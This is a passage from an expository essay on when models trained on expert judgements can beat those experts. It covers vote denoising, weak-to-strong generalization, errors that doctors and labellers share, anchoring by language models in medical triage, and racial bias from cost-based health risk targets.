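Now suppose that 20 percent of applications fool all five officers. They might come from firms whose accounts look healthy because of a bookkeeping practice that none of the officers learned to question. Each officer is still right 70 percent of the time overall, so each must be right on 0.70/0.80, or 87.5 percent, of the remaining applications. If their errors there are independent, the majority is right on 98.4 percent of those applications. The majority is therefore right on 0.80 × 0.984, or 78.7 percent, of all applications.

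| Officers voting | All errors independent | 20% of cases fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 80.0% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | cannot pass 80% |

An officer's individual score is the same in both columns, so the bank cannot use it to tell how well the vote performs. In the right-hand column, hiring or copying more officers hardly helps, because the first five already provide almost all of the available gain.

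Normally only one officer decides each application, so a model that copies the officers takes this vote by pooling similar applications that different officers handled.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Voting is only one way a model can outperform the experts it copies. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three and test each on simulated experts. They started with a network of facts, such as who was born where, that was structured like real-world knowledge, and replaced all the names with invented ones so that no language model could know the answers in advance. Each simulated expert then produced paragraphs stating its own version of the facts, and the researchers trained a language model on those paragraphs.

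The voting effect, called "skill denoising", requires experts who answer the same range of questions and make uncorrelated errors. The test questions must also come from that range. In one experiment, each expert answered 20 percent of the questions correctly and gave a randomly chosen wrong answer to the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 percent.

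A vote can succeed even when four voters in five are wrong, because the wrong answers scatter. If 100 such experts name someone's birthplace, about 20 name the right town, while the other 80 spread their votes over many towns. A loan decision has only two possible answers, so the errors cannot scatter. If each officer were right 20 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong on nearly every application. The result therefore provides little evidence that voting would work for approving loans or deciding whether a tumour is malignant.

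"Skill selection" works even if non-experts share their misconceptions. It requires that experts produce more of the record on the subjects they know best. Imagine that Officer A is right on 90 percent of farm loans and 50 percent of shop loans, while Officer B is the reverse. With equal numbers of each, both are right 70 percent of the time overall. If the bank sends each officer 80 percent of the loans in their stronger field, a copy that imitates the record is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82 percent of the time. It beats both officers without any change in temperature. (Zhang and colleagues' proof that plain imitation cannot do this assumes that every expert is equally likely to handle any case.)

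For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that the data must meet. Let r_a(x) be expert a's expected score on case x, and g(a|x) the share of such cases that a handled. Then, averaged over the test cases:

[r_a(x) − r_b(x)] × [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] must be greater than 0

In the example, the product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for farm loans and (−0.4) × (−0.6) = 0.24 for shop loans. If the bank assigned the loans at random, the product would be zero, and the copy would be right 70 percent of the time, the same as the officers. If the bank sent each officer mostly the wrong kind of loan, the copy would be right only 58 percent of the time.

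In their experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert correct knowledge of 1 or 10 percent of the whole. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate. Accuracy fell when experts wrote more about topics outside their expertise.

A chess study suggests that it helps to keep track of which expert knows what. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) combines five models, each trained on one grandmaster's games, with a mechanism that chooses among them. This combination played better than an identical design whose component models had trained on shuffled games from all the players. But the opponent was Stockfish at its lowest level, so the result does not show that the combination could beat the grandmasters it copied.

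The remaining kind, "skill generalisation", concerns questions that none of the experts can answer. One expert might know which country a singer comes from, and another might know that country's capital. Neither can name the capital of the singer's country, but a model that has learned from both might. To teach the model the form of such questions, Abreu and colleagues included 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both facts. They then tested it on questions where the two facts were known by different experts.

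The model answered 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule, although it could state nearly all of the separate facts. Rephrasing the training paragraphs raised its accuracy to 37 percent. Accuracy exceeded 60 percent when the model wrote out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues point out that this makes the problem one of selection again, since each step is then a question that some expert could answer.

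Generalisation is the only one of the three that goes beyond what the experts could do themselves. The experiment made it easier than it would be in practice, because the experts never stated a wrong fact. If each fact were right only 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, a chain of two would be right 64 percent of the time. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is artificial and that the taxonomy does not cover discovering skills that no expert has.

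### How common training affects the vote

People in the same profession are unlikely to make independent errors because they share training and rules. The officers of one bank learn from the same credit manual and apply the same limit on debt. Doctors in a specialty read the same textbooks, follow the same guidelines and sit the same examinations. A shared guideline leaves less for a vote among doctors to correct. A correct one makes every doctor more accurate, which leaves less noise for a model that copies them to remove, while a wrong one makes many of them wrong about the same patients.

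If Zhang and colleagues are right about why their 1500 cap failed, something similar happens in chess, where stronger players choose more similar moves. This would also fit the older finding that copying improves on novices much more than on experts. If so, denoising may gain least from a group of well-trained professionals.

Abreu and colleagues introduce selection for this reason, saying that people's errors outside their own field are "rarely uncorrelated". But neither they nor Zhang and colleagues measured the correlation among real professionals. The experimenters set the error patterns of the simulated experts.

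Selection is more likely to work in professional settings. Family doctors refer patients with heart trouble to cardiologists, and a bank may have a farming desk, so much of the record comes from people who know the field. But the experts in Abreu and colleagues' paper wrote about a topic in proportion to how often they were right about it, and few workplaces assign cases that way. A bank may assign them by region or seniority, or to whoever is free. The model also needs a cue that identifies the kind of case. If the file does not show that a business is a farm, the model cannot apply the farming desk's judgement to it.

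Denoising and selection also help only with the kinds of cases that the experts' decisions cover. They can make a copy more accurate than any of the forty officers on ordinary applications, but they provide no reason to trust it on a kind of application that none of the officers handled.

### A strong student and a weak supervisor

In the examples so far, the copy has known only what the experts' decisions could teach it. A large language model starts with much more, because it has learned from a vast amount of text before it sees an expert's verdict. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from a team at OpenAI, tested whether such a model could learn from a supervisor less capable than itself and still use what it knows, with a small model standing in for the human expert.

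They first trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct answers as well, to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student's performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if it is only as accurate as its supervisor and 1 if it reaches its ceiling. In one test with photographs, the supervisor was 56.6 percent accurate, the student 64.2 percent and the ceiling 74.9 percent. The PGR was (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.42.

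Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40 percent when supervisor and student were closer in size. They usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to copying expert evaluators.

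The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisors' labels more often than those labels were right, so they must have repeated some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fit the labels more closely. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that point requires knowing the correct answers.

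Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suspected that this depends on how easily the student can predict the errors. They tested the idea on science questions by changing the kind of mistake the supervisor made while holding its accuracy fixed. When the mistakes followed from information the student also had, the student could reproduce them and improved very little, but when they were random, it became far more accurate than its labels. They also tried rewarding the student for being confident even where it disagreed with the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

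These results probably overstate how well a model that copies human experts would do. Burns and colleagues warn that models trained on human writing may become very good at predicting what people will say, which would make human errors easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors. The students' earlier training may also have included questions much like the test questions, along with good human answers.

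### Which errors the student inherits

Later theory explains why a supervisor's value depends on more than its accuracy. According to the summary of earlier work in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), students outperform their supervisors when they cannot fit the supervisors' mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that too much training on the supervisor's labels undoes the benefit.

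Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple case. Call the truth f and the supervisor's error e. The student can express only some patterns in the data. Write P for the part of a quantity that the student can express and Q for the part that it cannot, and let ‖·‖² stand for the mean square. Then:

supervisor's squared error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's squared error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖²

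The student inherits the first term in full. It avoids the rest of the supervisor's error, ‖Qe‖², but adds an error of its own, ‖Qf‖², from the part of the truth it cannot express. So it beats its supervisor if ‖Qe‖² is larger than ‖Qf‖². A linear copy makes the same tradeoff when it discards an officer's noise together with her valid exceptions.

Suppose an officer undervalues applicants from one postcode and gives income too much weight. A copy that doesn't use postcode drops the first error, unless other cues stand in for postcode, but it keeps the second. An officer with large errors of the first kind could therefore be better to copy than a more accurate colleague whose errors are all of the second kind. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's squared error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

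The formula holds for students that respond linearly to their labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. The gain can be large in other simple models too. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in one type of two-layer network the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. It also identifies conditions under which the student does not improve at all.

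A student model can become less accurate than its supervisor when the supervisor labels cases unlike those it was trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. The student trained on those labels was less accurate than the supervisor on 11 of the 19.

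Their remedy is to use several supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each. In most cases the best supervisor ended up with the most weight, without any correct answers to guide the choice. But the student starts from the examples that all the supervisors agree on, and treats them as easy. If the supervisors share a mistake, those examples will include it.

The largest gain so far comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of judging which chat answer people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents in parallel then took five more days to find a method that reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the same method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best method reached 0.75 on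 mathematics and made the student worse on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was within the noise.

The near-complete recovery on the chat task depended on having correct answers to score against. The agents never received the answers directly, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so they could keep the methods that worked. A bank without default data could not search for a method this way. Several of the methods also weigh the supervisor's label against the student's own prediction. The more a student relies on its own predictions, the less useful the experts' track record is for judging its accuracy, which may be higher or lower than theirs.

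### Agreement among supervisors

Comparing experts' decisions reveals only the errors on which they differ, and Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled cases would not change this. If the truth shifted by some amount and every expert's error shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction, their labels would not change.

In the example above, all five loan officers misjudged 20 percent of applications, each officer was right 70 percent of the time, and the vote was right 78.7 percent of the time. If those applications had instead been easy and all five officers had judged them correctly, each officer would have been right 90 percent of the time and the vote 98.7 percent. The votes would be the same in both cases, and so would a copy fitted to them.

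The bank can tell the two apart only by using cases with known outcomes, but it may not need very many. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number needed to weight the supervisors depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved. With five officers there are at most four such differences, however complicated the student is. Li and Cai find that using the supervisors together with a few known outcomes can beat any method that uses the outcomes alone, if some combination of the supervisors already captures most of the truth.

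## Mistakes the experts share

If all five loan officers make mistakes in the same direction, neither a vote among them nor a formula fitted to their scores can correct those mistakes. Much of the best evidence on shared errors comes from medicine, because hospitals often know what happened to patients after the doctors decided.

### Shared error, noise and missing information

Take all the patients who look alike on every cue the doctors could have used. Let μ be the share of them who have the disease, and let m be the probability that doctors give such a patient on average, over many doctors and many occasions. The shared error for this kind of patient is

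s = m − μ

If 10 percent of patients with certain findings are having a heart attack, and doctors on average put the chance at 4 percent, the shared error is −6 percentage points.

Now let Y be 1 if a patient has the disease and 0 if she doesn't. For a single judgement J by a doctor who knows only the cues, the average squared error is again squared bias plus variance, but with a third term:

average of (J − Y)² = s² + variance of J + μ(1 − μ)

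The variance of J includes noise and each doctor's personal leanings. The term μ(1 − μ) comes from missing information, since the cues cannot show which of the ten patients is having a heart attack. A doctor who says 10 percent every time judges these patients' risk correctly, yet her average squared error is still 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. A shared error of 6 points adds only 0.0036 to that, so doctors are unlikely to notice it from experience. A hospital would need at least 100 such patients before a 6-point error began to stand out, because even with 100 the observed rate of heart attacks has a standard error of 3 points.

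Information counts as missing only if it wasn't among the cues the doctors had, for example because nobody took an X-ray. If an X-ray shows a feature that radiologists never look at, ignoring that feature is part of their shared error.

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on how people label data for AI and object to the common practice of treating disagreement between labellers as noise. Their argument is convincing for a question such as whether a comment is offensive. People from different groups can answer it differently without any of them being wrong, so there may be no single μ from which to measure an error. The argument is much less convincing for whether a cell is cancerous, because that question has an answer even when pathologists disagree.

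### Tests that repeat the mistake

Model builders usually test a copy on cases held out from training. If the same kind of experts label those cases, the test contains the same mistake as the training data. Each label is the true value μ plus the shared error s and some noise, and a good copy returns μ + s. Subtracting one from the other cancels s, so the copy appears to have no error beyond the noise in the labels. A model that returned μ would differ from the labels by s as well as the noise, so it would score worse.

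Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a panel of radiologists consistently misses the same 30 of them but raises no false alarms. If models are scored by how often they agree with the panel, a perfect copy of the panel scores 100 percent, even though it finds only 70 of the 100 sick patients. A model that diagnoses all 1,000 patients correctly scores 97 percent, because the test counts the 30 cases the panel missed as false alarms. A hospital that chose the model with the higher score would choose the copy. Testing on more patients would not help, because the panel would mislabel them in the same way.

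Labellers can also pick up a shared error from a model. Munir and colleagues describe a shift towards having people check a model's proposed labels, and report that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to dispute it. If ten people accept the same wrong suggestion, their agreement looks like ten independent judgments.

### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

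Radiologists commonly grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old research on white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from factors outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the scale doesn't capture.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a 2021 study that addressed this question by training a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score for a knee, instead of a radiologist's grade, from the X-ray alone. The researchers trained and developed the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 others.

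In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from radiologists and 6.1 points among patients with the same score from the network. The network's reading of the X-ray therefore accounted for 43 percent of the gap (95 percent confidence interval 33 to 56), and the radiologists' grade for 9 percent (3 to 16). The network's reading also accounted for more of the gaps by income and education than the grade did.

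| Gap in reported pain | Explained by the radiologists' grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Less and more education | 8% | 30% |

The network predicted pain better than the grade did even among patients of the same racial group, so it probably wasn't just recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and guessing the pain from that. More likely, the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the scale leaves out. More radiologists would not have found these signs, since even a reader who applied the scale perfectly would have left them out. A network trained to reproduce the grades could have passed every test against radiologists and still missed them.

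Both measures predict pain poorly. The network explains 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade explains 10 percent. The researchers could not say which features the network used. The scale measures visible damage, so predicting pain poorly does not make it wrong, but it leads to errors when surgeons treat a low grade as evidence that the pain comes from elsewhere. In a simulation that offered surgery to people with severe pain and severe damage, replacing the grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11 to 22 percent. Nobody has shown that those extra patients would benefit from an operation.

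The network still drew on the radiologists' knowledge, because during training it also learned to predict 19 features that they had coded. This fits Dawes's view that experts are better at observing than at combining what they observe. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network's advantage over the grade shrank. It explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for equally large training sets that included Black patients.

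### Testing for heart attacks

The knee study concerns a rule that radiologists learn, but doctors can also share an error they did not learn from a textbook. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer looked for such an error in emergency departments. They trained a model to predict which patients would be found to have a blocked heart artery needing treatment if tested. They then looked for patients whose predicted risk did not match the doctor's decision about testing.

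A mismatch does not prove that the doctor made a mistake, because the doctor may have noticed something that is not in the record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to the patients. They found over-testing, since doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk and those tests seldom found anything to treat. Under-testing is harder to establish because untested patients have no test results, so the researchers looked at the later health records of untested patients with high predicted risk. Many of these patients went on to have serious heart problems, and some died.

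Doctors might still have had good reasons not to test those patients, for instance if they were too frail for treatment. To check, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived on emergency shifts that tested more with those who arrived on shifts that tested less. Patients do not choose their shift, so patients on different shifts should be similar on average. The comparison confirmed both errors, and high-risk patients did better when they arrived on a shift that tested more.

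Mullainathan and Obermeyer think faulty judgement leads the same doctors to test both too much and too little. Financial incentives could explain the overtesting, but not easily the undertesting. Doctors seem to use too simple a model of risk and to give too much weight to symptoms that are striking or typical of a heart attack, especially chest pain. A patient with chest pain and little else wrong is then likely to be tested, while a patient without chest pain may not be, despite having many less obvious risk factors. The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive.

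A regression fitted to these doctors' decisions would copy the large weight on chest pain and apply it on every shift.

### How much of the error a copy inherits

The arithmetic of held-out tests assumes that the copy learns the shared error perfectly. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on labelling blood cells that measured how much of the shared error a neural network learned. The labellers were students and users of a medical labelling app, so the study is more about shared error in general than about experts.

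The prevalence effect is the tendency of people searching for something to miss more of it when it is rare. In a laboratory task where 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells on average. A majority vote of seven students missed slightly more, as one would expect when the typical voter is wrong more often than right.

In the field experiment, 290 participants labeled cells on the app, and 20 percent of the cells were cancerous. In one condition, participants answered yes or no. The researchers labeled each image with the share of "yes" answers among nine people, then trained neural networks on these labels. The labels missed 28 percent of the cancerous cells, and the networks missed 24 percent on images they had not trained on.

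Epping and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have fully inherited the labellers' bias. But the improvement might come entirely from reduced noise, with the shared error intact. Some of those 28 percent were presumably mislabelled only because of which nine people happened to see them, and a network that learns from many similar images can average out such accidents.

The networks were also worse calibrated than their training labels in every condition. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 percent of the cells rated 30 percent likely to be cancerous are cancerous. A doctor who relies on a network's probabilities could therefore be worse off than with the original labels, even though the network misses fewer cells.

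What helped most was a small set of cells with known answers, which the app already mixed into the task to give people feedback. In other conditions participants gave a probability instead of yes or no. The researchers averaged these judgements for each image and adjusted the average p with a formula:

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α · ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here f is the corrected probability, and the cells with known answers determine α and β. If α and β are both 1, for example, a group estimate of 35 percent becomes 59 percent, so a cell the group would have missed counts as cancerous. With this correction, the labels missed only about 9 percent of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the others. Networks trained on the corrected labels also improved. Correcting each person's estimates separately still left individuals missing around 60 percent of the cancerous cells.

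Two numbers were enough because the shared error was mostly a uniform bias towards "no". If the labellers had overlooked one type of cancerous cell, the researchers would have needed known answers for that type. Some of the misses may have been a response to the scoring rather than errors of judgement. The app ranked people in the yes-or-no condition by accuracy, and someone trying to maximise accuracy should say "no" more readily when cancerous cells are rare.

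The study also relied on experts for its correct answers, which three specialists in blood disease supplied for the students' images. The experiments could reveal mistakes that amateurs make and specialists don't, but if all three specialists had misread a cell, their misreading would have counted as correct.

### Language models that anchor

A large language model can acquire experts' errors even if no one trains it to match their verdicts. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a model trained largely on medical text written by people may absorb the habits of thought that mislead clinicians. The best known is anchoring, in which a doctor settles on a first impression and fails to revise it as new evidence comes in.

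Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, found a clear case of it in triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs care. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read conversations between a nurse and a patient and chose one of five levels of urgency at five points in each conversation. The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance agreement, and large mistakes lower the score more than small ones. The models scored between .59 and .70 when given the patient's complete written record. They did worse with the conversations at every point, and did not consistently improve as they read more.

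This happened because the models' answers were largely fixed after the first four turns, in which the patient explains why she has come. Deleting those turns changed the models' accuracy at nearly every later point, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. Yet the models could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked to. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the typical probability of the correct level fell to between a half and a sixth of its earlier value as the conversation went on. Letting the models reason at length before answering did not solve the problem.

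If the models had learned to anchor from clinicians, we might expect clinicians to anchor on the same conversations. Srirag and colleagues gave 50 of these conversations to three emergency clinicians and let the clinicians and the models decide when to commit to an answer. The clinicians waited longer and scored between .89 and .94, while the best model scored .30.

The comparison probably makes the clinicians look less prone to anchoring than they are at work. They were reading invented conversations with no patient waiting, and might well anchor more at the end of a night shift. The urgency levels counted as correct also came from hospital records or from clinicians, so a high score shows agreement with the profession, not that patients did well. But the contrast is far too large to fit the idea that the models simply reproduced what clinicians do with these cases.

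The models did share errors with one another. They agreed more with each other than with the correct answers, and all six put too many patients in the middle levels of urgency. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports on 1,000 exam-style cases retold in different voices with the same clinical facts. When one case used a clinician's language, 8 of 11 models diagnosed Pick's disease, a form of dementia. When the same facts came in a voice marked by the patient's culture, 8 of 11 diagnosed Lewy body dementia. Larger models were more accurate overall but showed no sign of being less affected by the voice. A hospital that uses one language model to check another may therefore get little protection.

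Earlier models also tended to follow the patient's opinion. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients suggested a wrong diagnosis. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 39 percentage points, and 81 percent of its errors matched the suggestion, compared with the third expected if errors were random. Accuracy fell by only 7 to 9 points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so this weakness had already shrunk considerably by 2024. The 2026 results on triage and on voice show that newer models still react too strongly to how a case is presented.

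### The same name for different mistakes

Researchers often describe models' errors with terms that psychologists and physicians invented for people. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), evaluators sorted errors using a taxonomy made for physicians. For instance, they recorded anchoring when a model stuck with a diagnosis of infection through three rounds of evidence and never found the patient's relapsed blood disease. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* describes another mistake a tired doctor could make. A patient with epilepsy collapses, and the model chooses seizure as the diagnosis even though the heart trace shows a complete block.

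When a model's mistake has the same name as one doctors make, the model didn't necessarily inherit it from them and won't necessarily make it when they do. "Availability bias" is an example. In doctors, the term means giving too much weight to a diagnosis they have recently encountered. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of emergency physicians who did this. In the GPT-5.2 analysis, it means favouring a diagnosis that is familiar or probably over-represented in the training data. A doctor who saw a blood clot in the lung on Monday may suspect one too often on Tuesday, whereas the model's errors will cluster around diseases that people write about a lot.

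*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) warns that similar behaviour in people and models is not evidence of the same underlying process. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), earlier experiments found that models resist a misleading number when they are confident and give way when they are unsure, regardless of whether they are accurate. If that holds in medicine, a model will anchor in the cases where it is unsure, which may not be the cases where a doctor is unsure.

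To find out whether a clinician and a model fail together, someone has to give both of them the same cases. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals do this before they adopt a model. The clinician judges each case without seeing the model's answer, the model judges it separately, and evaluators score both against an agreed standard. They illustrate it with an invented audit of 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
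|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinician is wrong on 9.5 percent of cases and the model on 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71 percent of cases (0.095 × 0.075). In fact, both are wrong on 1.5 percent, which is 2.1 times as high. A second model with the same accuracy might have made all of its errors on cases the clinician also got wrong, and overall accuracy would not have distinguished the two models.

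Differences in difficulty between cases can produce even this overlap, so it does not show that the model copied anything. Suppose a tenth of the cases are hard, and the clinician gets 40 percent of those wrong and the model 30 percent. On the other cases, the clinician gets 6.1 percent wrong and the model 5 percent. If their errors are independent within each group, the hard cases that both get wrong make up 1.2 percent of all cases and the others 0.3 percent, which gives the 1.5 percent in the table. Amoei and colleagues report something similar from breast screening, where tumours that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI.

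Existing evidence suggests that clinicians and language models share only some of their mistakes. According to Amoei and colleagues, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found that physicians' errors on 2,133 written cases differed more from models' errors than models' errors differed from each other.

A smaller comparison shows why a single figure for overlap can mislead. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior physicians working alone mostly failed on 17 of 40 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 13 of those 17, so it had not inherited most of the physicians' errors. But the model failed on only four cases in total, and the senior physicians failed on all four. If the model's misses had fallen at random, this would happen about once in 38 times. A hospital would gain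 a lot by consulting such a model, but its physicians would be no help in catching the model's mistakes.

This independence can disappear when people and models work together. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48 percent of cases when it answered after the clinician, but in 3 percent when it answered first. These figures come from 58 sampled cases. They also say that, to their knowledge, nobody has published the full table for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own patients. Any such table would also depend on the standard used to judge the diagnoses. If that standard is a panel of specialists, and the clinicians, model and panel all make the same mistake, the table will count the case as one that clinicians and model both got right.

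### When the outcome misleads

Pain scores and later heart problems helped reveal shared errors because doctors' opinions did not determine them. But a model trained on outcomes can also learn a systematic mistake if the outcome is a poor stand-in for what matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found such a mistake in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program was supposed to find patients with the greatest health needs, but its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year.

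The model predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. At the median risk score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score where the health system automatically selected patients for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that may include difficulty getting to a doctor and distrust of the health system. A model that predicted costs correctly was therefore bound to underestimate Black patients' needs. In a simulated fair selection that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

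They then trained new models on the same data with different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent Black when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The model trained on illnesses was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-ranked patients accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the model trained on cost.

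Doctors had the final say on enrolment for many patients, so they could have corrected the program's errors. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the health system had picked at random among patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by their own test a difference this size could easily be chance. If the health system had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, 26.9 percent of those enrolled would have been Black.

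Any health system with laboratory records could have noticed the problem beforehand by comparing the program's scores with patients' health. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function, and found that Black patients were sicker on each of these at the same score. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional check of validity as a reliable measure. That is true of a check on how well the program predicts costs, but too pessimistic about checks in general.

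More information does not necessarily help a model whose target is wrong. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the same program and examines which risk factors a model should use when it predicts a stand-in, such as cost in place of need. Including a factor does harm if, with the other factors held fixed, it raises the predicted cost but is associated with lower need. Living near a hospital might be an example, if people who live nearby go more often for mild illnesses.

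### Which errors a better target can expose

A better target can contain errors, as long as they differ from the experts' errors. Suppose that for some kind of case the correct value is μ, the recorded outcome is off by b on average, and the experts share an error s. A model trained on the outcome returns μ + b, while a copy of the experts returns μ + s. Comparing the two shows only the difference, s − b. If b is zero, this difference is the whole shared error. If b equals s and neither is zero, the models agree but are both wrong. If the experts are right and the outcome is distorted, the experts appear to be mistaken.

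Comparing the models works best when experts give the wrong weight to something in the record, as with chest pain, or overlook something in it, as with the knee X-rays. It also works when experts are biased in one direction on a whole class of cases, as the people labelling blood cells were. In all three examples, the model has access to the neglected information, and something other than the labellers' opinion determines the correct answer.

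Training a model on outcomes does much less to correct experts' shared mistakes when similar experts also determine those outcomes. If cardiologists underestimate heart disease in women, they may also diagnose it less often in women, and a model trained on later diagnoses will underestimate it too. Deaths would be a better target in this case because they are counted whether or not the disease was diagnosed.

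Using several targets can help if each has a different source of distortion. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for choosing among candidate outcomes with little data. It tests the method on the health-cost example, using 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of those available, to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness. But the recorded illnesses also depend partly on who sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis. Choosing among these three outcomes cannot remove a distortion that affects them all.

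Mistakes in how experts read unrecorded cues are the hardest to find with a model trained on outcomes. An emergency doctor may react to how a patient looks or breathes, but if the file doesn't mention it, the model cannot show whether doctors read that sign correctly. Comparing shifts when doctors test many patients with shifts when they test few can still show that too few patients were tested, because it doesn't require knowing what the doctors saw.

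Repayment is a good target for the bank because whether borrowers repay doesn't depend on what the officers believe. But repayment records can reveal only the officers' misplaced trust. If the officers distrust a harmless bookkeeping practice, they refuse loans to firms that use it, so the bank never learns whether those firms would have repaid.

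## Data shaped by the experts' own decisions

Experts' decisions can remove outcomes from the records. When a loan officer refuses a firm a loan, the records can't show whether it would have repaid. Decisions can also add information. A doctor who suspects an infection orders a blood culture, and the order is in the patient's file before anyone knows the result. A model given the file can use the order, and so the doctor's suspicion, to predict the infection. Either effect can make a model look accurate on recorded cases even if it would be no help with a patient or borrower whom the experts misjudged.

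### Predicting outcomes from the hospital bill

A model's test results suffer from label leakage when its inputs contain hints of the answer that would not exist when the prediction was needed. In medicine the hint is often a clinician's order. In an example from *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), patients with abnormal white blood cell counts are, on average, more likely to be alive three years later than patients whose counts were normal but taken at an unusual time. A count taken in the middle of the night usually means somebody was worried about the patient, and that worry predicts survival better than the count's value does.

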